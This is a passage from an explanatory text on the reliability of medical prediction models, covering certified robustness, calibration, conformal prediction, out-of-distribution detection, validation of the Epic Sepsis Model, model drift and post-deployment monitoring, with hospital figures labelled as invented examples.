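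Most classifiers do badly on very noisy images, so Hedayatnia and colleagues remove much of the noise with an image-generating model before classification. They train the classifier on the cases where this denoising works worst. The table compares their results with the other methods' results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified.

| Certificate | Images | Changes covered | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
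|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verification | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Complete verification | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Lipschitz constant of 1 | CIFAR-10 | distance 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz constant of 1 | ImageNet | distance 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz constant of 1 | ImageNet | distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | distance 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
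| Smoothing | ImageNet | distance 1 | 79% | 64% |

Rows with different distances are not directly comparable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 amounts to a Euclidean distance of 1.74, far more than 0.14. Smoothing has a much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at distance 1, where the distances match. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 95% interval for their 64% runs from about 54% to 73%, but even the lower end is more than twice 22.4%. Smoothing requires thousands of runs per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

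On the NIH chest X-rays, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracies of 61.9% at distance 0.5 and 41.4% at distance 1.

All these distances are small. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a change of distance 1, spread evenly, moves each value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps.

### What robustness costs

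The highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 per value is 73.71%, about twice the certified accuracy in the table for the same changes. Part of the difference arises because making a network provably robust lowers its accuracy overall. The certified network's ordinary accuracy is 57.2%, compared with 93.68% for the network with the highest accuracy under attack.

Making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs, even when the robustness is not proved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap on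 CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points and the other two hardly change. Many of the robust models had millions of additional training images, so the gap may be larger when both kinds of model are trained on the same data.

If the hypothetical hospital's error rate rose from 2% to nearly 10%, protection against an attack that may never happen would not be worth the extra errors. However, the hospital would have to measure the drop in accuracy on X-rays, because it could be quite different from the drop on CIFAR-10.

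Researchers disagree about whether the loss is inherent. Tsipras and colleagues argued that it can be, using an example in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and a small change cannot reverse it. Many other features are only weakly related to the label individually, but together they predict it almost perfectly. An attacker can shift each weak feature just enough to point to the wrong label. In this example, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. More data or a better algorithm would not change these limits. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also argues that there is a trade-off, but between robustness and a network's ability to tell classes apart.

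But this example depends on its particular distribution. If any two images with different labels are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier can give every point within $\epsilon$ of an image that image's label without conflict, making it both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If real photographs are like this, the loss comes from limited data, unsuitable models or imperfect training. The leaderboard gives this view some support, because ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack have both risen since Madry and colleagues' model.

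Closing the rest of the gap could still be impractical. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that current methods would level off at about 90% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and would need about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to get there. Training the best model took a little over $10^{21}$.

Better algorithms might make predictors robust to attack with less loss of ordinary accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that aims to do this, and evaluates it by the mean of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. That mean can rise while ordinary accuracy stays below that of an ordinarily trained network. One earlier method in the paper's comparison has 52.1% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Bunzel lists about 73% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

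### Wrong answers and larger changes

A certified answer can still be wrong, as with the voting certificate against planted images. If the classifier misses a pneumonia and the certified radius is 1.16, it also misses the pneumonia in every version of the image within that distance. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the model makes its prediction, and no current method comes close to that.

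Many ordinary changes fall outside the radius. If a technician's settings brighten all 10,000 pixels of an X-ray by 0.05, the Euclidean distance is 5. The classifier may still classify the brightened image correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it. Moving to a new scanner can change images by much more, so certificates for old-scanner images provide no assurance about new-scanner images, where the error rate is 11%.

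A radius can also be too large. Suppose a faint shadow, the only sign of an early pneumonia, darkens 100 pixels by 0.1. The distance between the images with and without the shadow is $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$. If the classifier correctly classifies the image without the shadow as healthy with a certified radius of 1.16, it must classify the image with the shadow as healthy too. The hospital would therefore need to keep the radius smaller than the change made by the faintest sign of disease it wants the classifier to detect.

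## Can a predictor tell when it is likely to be wrong?

Even a certified answer can be wrong, so it helps if a predictor can indicate how likely an error is, as the expert group wanted. Most classifiers attach a number to each answer, such as "pneumonia, 97%". A hospital can trust that number only if about 97% of the answers marked 97% are right.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If $\hat{y}$ is its answer and $\hat{p}$ its confidence, then for every value $p$

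$$\Pr(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

Confidence can be calibrated without showing which predictions are likely to be wrong. If the invented classifier reported 98% confidence on every X-ray, it would be perfectly calibrated on its test set, where it is right 98% of the time. It would also report 98% on the new-scanner images, where only 89% of its answers are right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ test images into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and averages the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

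$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose the classifier has a mean confidence of 99.9% on 8,000 of its test images and is right on 99.5% of them. On the other 2,000, its mean confidence is 97% but it is right on only 92%. The ECE is then $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 5 \approx 1.3$ percentage points.

Binning can hide large errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a model that gives every input a slightly different probability close to 50%, although each input's label is certain. Each probability is wrong by about 50 points, but the errors cancel within wide bins, so the binned ECE is almost zero. They prove that without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful upper limit on the exact error of a model with continuous outputs. The binned error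 does have such a limit. With 95% confidence, it is at most 2.4 points above the value measured on 10,000 images.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were overconfident, typically with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4 to 10 points. A possible explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the smooth loss by making the network more confident, even if its accuracy on new images doesn't justify that.

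Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. For two classes with a score difference of $z$, the confidence in the higher-scoring class becomes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

With $z = 4$, the confidence is 98% at $T = 1$ and 88% at $T = 2$. The answer stays the same, because dividing by a positive number does not change which score is higher. The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-back images. For one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, this cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3.

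### Calibration after a shift

A temperature fitted to images from the old scanner may be wrong for images from the new one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019 in which accuracy and calibration worsened under distribution shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that fitting the temperature on clear images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones. One model's ECE was 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after.

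In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer image models with extensive pretraining were underconfident on ImageNet. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 points, which temperature scaling cut to 1.6. A distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it partly corrected the underconfidence. On the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, the ECE of these models fell by 2 to 4 points, while that of three older models rose by 2 to 5. Temperature scaling removed the underconfidence that had offset the effect of the shift. On the most heavily corrupted images, it raised the ECE of another of the newer models by 3.4 points.

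The benefit did not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained such models on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration worsened along with accuracy for every type of model.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including chest X-rays from different scanners and populations. For single models, the most effective step was adding unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to fit the temperature. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary calibration images was enough. But this often worsened calibration on the source distribution, and it tended to harm calibration when several models' predictions were averaged. Averaging itself helped, as did starting from a large pretrained model.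 None of these steps guarantees good calibration on a particular new scanner.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Sets are most useful when there are many possible answers, so suppose the supplier also sells a version of its software that chooses among six findings: pneumonia, fluid, a collapsed lung, a fracture, a tumour or nothing abnormal. The figures for this version are also invented. With a coverage target of 90%, split conformal prediction works as follows.

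1. Train the classifier and make no further changes to it.
2. Take 999 new images with confirmed findings, the calibration set. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right finding.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold $\hat{q}$. In general, for $n$ scores and a miss rate of $\alpha$, take the score in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.
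4. For a new image, return every finding whose score is at most $\hat{q}$.

If $\hat{q}$ is 0.85, the set contains every finding to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns an image 55% for pneumonia, 30% for fluid and less than 15% for each other finding, the set is {pneumonia, fluid}.

The proof requires only that the images be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent.

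Adding the new image, with its still unknown right finding, to the calibration set gives 1,000 scores. These are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ties can only raise the coverage). The set contains the right finding exactly when the new score is no higher than the 900th smallest of the other 999. This happens when its rank is at most 900, which has probability 900/1,000, or 90%. The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is, but a poor one returns larger sets.

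The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for independent images and scores without ties, the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 999 calibration images, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%, and with 99 images, between 83% and 95%. Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration set, but it retrains the model for every candidate answer. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) uses it to get more stable coverage from limited data.

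With only two possible answers, prediction sets can be nearly useless. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) describe two ways to reach 90% coverage in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*. Software could give a single right answer to 80% of patients, both answers to 10% and a single wrong answer to 10%, or it could give both answers to 90% and a single wrong answer to the other 10%.

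With the original pneumonia classifier, the problem is instead that 8–10% of the sets are empty. The classifier is right on 98% of images, so a 90% target puts the threshold below 0.5, which leaves some sets empty and none containing both answers.

### What the guarantee omits

Suppose the coverage of the six-finding software is 92% on old-scanner images and 72% on new-scanner images. With 10% of images from the new scanner, the average is $0.9 \times 92\% + 0.1 \times 72\% = 90\%$, the guaranteed level. When the new scanner's share reaches 60%, coverage falls to $0.4 \times 92\% + 0.6 \times 72\% = 80\%$. Images from this changed mix are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images, so the proof does not apply.

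Mehrtens and colleagues found both problems in real medical images. Across seven skin conditions, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common conditions. In tissue images, coverage fell below the target both at new clinics and when only the share of tumour images changed. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored coverage.

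Newer studies report similar failures. On hospital records, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but less than that for several clinically important groups. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 period, found that the scores had risen sharply on the tasks with the worst failures. The distance between the old and new score distributions was 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

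### Why there is no guarantee for each patient

A patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out that a method with 95% coverage on average could have 0% coverage for everyone under 25. They credit Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no useful method can guarantee the target coverage for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

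The proof, as Angelopoulos and colleagues present it, changes the distribution very slightly. Choose any image $x$ and any finding, such as a fracture. Suppose one case in a billion is exactly this image with a fracture, and the image otherwise never occurs. The hospital's data almost certainly contain no such case, so the method returns the same sets as before. But in the changed distribution the right answer for $x$ is always "fracture", so a method with 90% coverage for every input must include "fracture" in the set for $x$ at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other finding. The method is therefore no more informative than one that ignores the image and lists all six findings 90% of the time.

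Strictly, the theorem concerns inputs that vary continuously. Digital X-rays have finitely many possible values, but so many that a hospital will practically never see the same image twice.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the groups are defined. Ordinary conformal prediction with a target of 99.5% achieves this, because even if all its misses fell in a single group of that size, they would affect only 5% of the group. The higher target makes the prediction sets much larger, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions.

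### Repairs and their prices

Group-wise conformal prediction can guarantee the target coverage in each of a few groups chosen in advance, such as the images from each scanner, by computing a separate threshold for each group. Harder groups get larger sets, and every group needs its own calibration images. Only about 100 of the 999 images would come from the new scanner, so coverage there could easily be as low as 83%. At a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine images gets no usable threshold, and its sets have to include every finding. Dividing patients by scanner, sex and nine age bands gives 36 groups, with an average of 28 images each.

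*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles overlapping groups, with a coverage error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of images per group. In a bound from *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), the possible shortfall in coverage doubles when a group becomes half as common. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) replaces groups of patients with two numbers, the classifier's confidence and a separate score for how far to trust its answer. It aims for the right coverage at each combination of the two, including high confidence with low trust.

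Weighted conformal prediction deals with a known shift. It gives each calibration score the same importance weight as before, 0.44 for old-scanner images and 6 for new-scanner ones, and sets the threshold so that 90% of the total weight lies at or below it. This restores 90% coverage on average over the new mix, but not for each scanner separately. Like importance weighting, the method can fail after a concept shift. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) addresses the case where the developer does not know how the mix has changed. The method in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights fixed in advance, for example lower ones for older cases, and its coverage falls by an amount that depends on how much the data have changed.

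Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no assumption about the shift. After each case it adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ used to set the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged, and a hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001. Adding up the adjustments over $T$ cases gives

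$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

Since $\alpha_t$ can move only slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, the right-hand side shrinks as $T$ grows. After 10,000 cases, the average miss rate is within 0.9 percentage points of 10%, regardless of which images arrived. But the software has to receive the correct answer soon after each prediction, and the miss rate can be much higher for a month even if the long-run average stays near 10%. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) examines how to extend such guarantees to groups.

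Conformal risk control addresses the fact that some misses matter more than others. It replaces the miss rate with any bounded loss that cannot increase when the set grows. If the loss on one image is at most 1, the method chooses the smallest threshold $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + 1\Big) \le \alpha$$

If $L_i$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, a 10% target allows 99 misses in 999 images, so the threshold is again the 900th smallest score. The hospital could instead count a missed tumour as 1 and a missed fracture as 0.2. To keep the expected loss below 0.02, the total loss over the 999 images can be at most 19. The guarantee still assumes exchangeability and still holds only on average.

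### Declining to answer

Selective prediction lets the classifier answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the other cases to a person. The hospital can choose a threshold by comparing how many images the classifier answers with how many of those answers are wrong. For the original pneumonia classifier, the invented results might be:

| Images answered | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
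|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.39% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.60% |

The last column is the exact binomial limit for a threshold chosen in advance. It rises again in the last row because 500 images are too few to prove a very low error rate. Mehrtens and colleagues saw the same effect in tissue images, where they could guarantee less accuracy with 1,000 calibration images than with 10,000. A hospital that picks the best row after seeing the results must also correct for having tried four thresholds.

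Selective prediction depends on how well confidence ranks the images, so a badly calibrated classifier can still do it well. With two classes, temperature scaling does not change the ranking, so it cannot improve the trade-off in the table.

Some studies use conformal prediction to identify likely errors, keeping only the answers whose prediction sets contain a single label. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against this because the guarantee applies to all sets together and does not ensure the accuracy of the single-label ones.

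The guarantee for selective prediction is also an average, and it too can fail when the data shift. If the predictor makes errors with high confidence on images from the new scanner, more of its answers will be wrong as the share of those images grows.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for chest X-rays will also assign a probability of pneumonia to an X-ray of a hand. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to identify inputs that do not come from the source distribution. The simplest ones flag images on which the classifier has low confidence, but its confidence can also be high on an unfamiliar image. For example, in a linear classifier without a constant term, doubling every feature doubles the score. This raises a confidence of 95% to 99.7%, although the new input may be unlike anything in the training data.

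Other detectors measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. All of them face the difficulty that the training data contain only familiar inputs, while unfamiliar ones can be almost anything. Fang and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect them. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the risk of a detector $h$ is

$$R(h) = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

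The training data give information about $R_{\text{in}}$ only, which matters when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. In an invented example, infants make up 4% of the hospital's archive, and 10% of the images received in use come from a source the software should not handle. If those images are all X-rays of hands, the detector should accept infants' chests. If they are all infants' chests from another clinic, indistinguishable from the hospital's own, the detector should flag every infant, because accepting them would be wrong on 10% of all images, while flagging them would be wrong on only 3.6% (4% of the other 90%). The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can learn the better rule for each.

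Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that in one such setting, learning is possible only if the model class contains practically every conceivable detector. Garov and Chaudhuri consider the existing theory highly pessimistic, since detectors work reasonably well in practice. Their paper, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), shows that detection becomes learnable in several of the impossible settings if one amount of training data no longer has to suffice for every case. A hospital training a detector would then not know in advance how much data is enough.

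*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes unfamiliar inputs as harder to detect when they contain a shortcut from the training data. An example would be an X-ray of a hand with the portable scanner's "P" in the corner.

The shortcut can also cause errors on an ordinary chest X-ray. If the hospital uses a portable scanner for a healthy patient's routine check, a classifier that relies on the "P" may report pneumonia with 99% confidence. Selective prediction accepts this answer, and conformal prediction with the old threshold returns a set containing only "pneumonia". A detector may not flag the image, because the archive contains many healthy lungs and many "P"s.

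*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) cites evidence that many out-of-distribution detectors fail in this way, because a strong shortcut keeps the model confident when it is wrong. It also argues that similar associations in training text cause language models to make confident errors that standard detectors miss and that persist in larger models. In the hospital's case, a stress test on portable X-rays of healthy people could reveal the problem.

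## How do predictors fare after deployment?

Some weaknesses in a predictor appear only when people outside the company that built it test it on their own cases. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a record system used in many US hospitals, is one of the most widely used machine-learning models in health care. It estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and alerts staff when the risk is high. Several research groups have tested it independently.

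### The Epic Sepsis Model

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight of them to find one case.

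Much of the difference in AUC comes from how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which is a form of leakage if the aim is to warn clinicians before they suspect sepsis.

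According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before use. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed, which is one for every 38 patients with an alert.

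Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. At these thresholds, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Following Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

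Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version for almost six months without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. An order for a lactic acid test suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first such order, the AUC under the definition that gave 0.89 fell to 0.75. They found no decline in performance over the study period.

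### A screening tool that held up

Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease has screened more than 600,000 people in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew random samples of photographs from this screening about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023 and had three specialists grade each photograph. The final sample contained 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The software recognised 97.0% of severe cases as severe and ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the other patients, about as well as in earlier studies. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but it refers moderate cases to a doctor too, so every patient with severe disease got a referral.

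This is good but limited evidence. There were no missed referrals among 146 severe cases, but the true miss rate could still be as high as 2% (the one-sided 95% limit). The researchers kept only photographs on which all three specialists agreed, which probably removed some difficult ones, and the software could not grade about a fifth of the photographs. Several of the researchers worked for Google. The result also doesn't extend to similar products. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* tested several in India and found that they detected between 60% and 98% of cases.

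### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how models age by simulating deployments. They combined four types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they repeatedly trained a model on one year of data and compared its squared error at the time of training with its error on later data:

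$$E_{\text{rel}}(\Delta t) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0+\Delta t)}{\mathrm{MSE}(t_0)}$$

Performance declined over time in 91% of the combinations. Sometimes the decline was gradual, but one neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate on the same data.

The 91% includes mild declines, and the researchers never updated the simulated models, so it is not a failure rate for systems in use. Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes and conclude that the causes of ageing lie in the models and not in the data. This seems too strong, because a fixed model's expected error can change only if the distribution changes, though the change may be too subtle to see in a graph. But the choice of model clearly affects how much a given change worsens performance.

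The performance of one deployed model declined very little until the pandemic. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to score more than five million patients on their risk of being hospitalised or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and found no significant decline in performance from 2016 to 2018. By 2020, however, the share of high-risk patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%.

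Most of this fall occurred because the outcome became rarer, dropping from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, so a larger share of the patients marked high-risk were false alarms. The score marks the top tenth of patients as high-risk, and this group contained about 48% of all cases in both 2016 and 2020, so the ranking was about as good as before. The AUC also stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the fall.

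### When predictions change the outcome

Predictions can also cause a shift themselves. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it changes the distribution of the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, the performative risk is

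$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z,\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ affects both the loss and the data distribution, whereas ordinary risk uses a fixed distribution. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the distribution it produces, so that retraining on that distribution returns the same model.

Suppose the hospital also uses a score that estimates each patient's risk of catching pneumonia during their stay (the figures are invented). Out of 10,000 patients, it gives 1,000 a risk of 30% and the rest a risk of 1%. Both estimates are correct for patients who get no extra care. Staff then give everyone with a score above 20% a treatment that prevents two thirds of cases.

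| | No treatment | Treatment above 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 90 of 9,000 | 90 of 9,000 |
| Share of flagged patients who fall ill | 30% | 10% |
| Share of all cases flagged in advance | 77% | 53% |

The score now seems to exaggerate the risk threefold because the treatment works. If the hospital retrains on the new data, the model will give these patients a score of 10%. Staff then stop treating them, 300 fall ill, and the next retraining restores the score of 30%. No score for this group can be accurate, because any score above 20% leads to a rate of 10% and any lower score leads to a rate of 30%.

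A stable score exists if staff respond more gradually. If the share of the group they treat rises linearly from none at a score of 0% to all at 40%, they treat half the group at a score of 20%, and 20% of the group then fall ill. The score is calibrated, but twice as many patients fall ill as when staff treated everyone in the group. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives examples in which perfectly calibrated predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes.

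Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model and found that its measured AUC dropped as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions stayed the same. They propose adding the prevented cases back. In the example, treatment prevented 200 cases among the 1,000 flagged patients, so adding them back raises the 10% to the correct 30%. This correction requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients could distort. The hospital could instead withhold the score for a random sample of patients, but those patients might miss a useful treatment.

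Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. The sepsis definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts only patients who received antibiotics and had a body fluid culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. The researchers acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect less likely.

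### Monitoring, step by step

Monitoring can begin with the inputs, because checking them doesn't require diagnoses. Suppose the X-ray classifier receives 100 images a day, of which 10 usually come from the new scanner, with a standard deviation of 3. A control chart raises an alarm when a quantity moves more than three standard deviations from its usual level, so more than 19 images from the new scanner would trigger one. If the new scanner's share jumps to 60%, the chart detects the change the same day.

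False alarms become a problem when there are many charts. If a quantity is normally distributed, its chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. A hospital that tracks 100 unrelated quantities can expect a false alarm about every four days. Wider limits reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes.

An input alarm also doesn't prove that the classifier has become less accurate. *The impact of updated imaging software* examined breast cancer models after an update to the software that produced their images, and found that some still worked well while others did not.

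The next step is to monitor the outputs, such as the share of X-rays that the classifier labels as pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a large jump in alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model at the start of the pandemic, although the hospitals had fewer patients. Such a jump can come from more disease, more errors or both. If radiologists adopt a broader definition of pneumonia, neither the images nor the outputs change, so monitoring them doesn't detect this concept shift.

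Measuring the error rate itself requires labels. Suppose a radiologist labels 200 randomly chosen images a week. At the usual error rate of 2%, the classifier gets about 4 of them wrong, and the chart raises an alarm at 10 or more errors. This gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. The chance of an alarm in any week is 90% if the error rate rises to 7%, but only 28% if it rises to 4%.

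The sample has to include images that the classifier reported as normal, because radiologists who read only the suspected pneumonias never see the cases it missed. For this reason, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends random checks where software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist.

Some labels arrive late, so a model that predicts 30-day survival can run for a month before anyone can check its first prediction. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also measuring how well such a model predicts five-day survival. This gives an earlier warning if whatever harms the 30-day predictions also affects the five-day ones.

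Hospitals would like to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new images without labelling them. The simplest method is to average the classifier's confidence, which works only if the classifier is still calibrated on those images. Reweighting old test results works only if there has been no concept shift. Every such estimate needs an assumption of this kind, because unlabelled images are compatible with more than one set of diagnoses.

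### When to retrain

Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration for small, frequent changes and retraining for large, lasting ones. Recalibration can correct for a disease becoming rarer, but it usually keeps the ranking, so it would not change which veterans are in the top tenth. Retraining is more useful when the relation between inputs and outcome has changed and there are enough new, correctly labelled cases.

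Retraining can cause new errors even without feedback. In one of Vela and colleagues' weather experiments, a network trained on only three months of data had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year. A longer history covers more seasons but includes more outdated cases. The new model may also fail on cases that the old one handled well, even if only the random seed has changed. Brant and colleagues warn that updates meant to improve a model can make it worse. A hospital can reduce this risk by running the new version silently alongside the old one and comparing their errors on the same recent cases for each scanner.

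### Recalls and missing denominators

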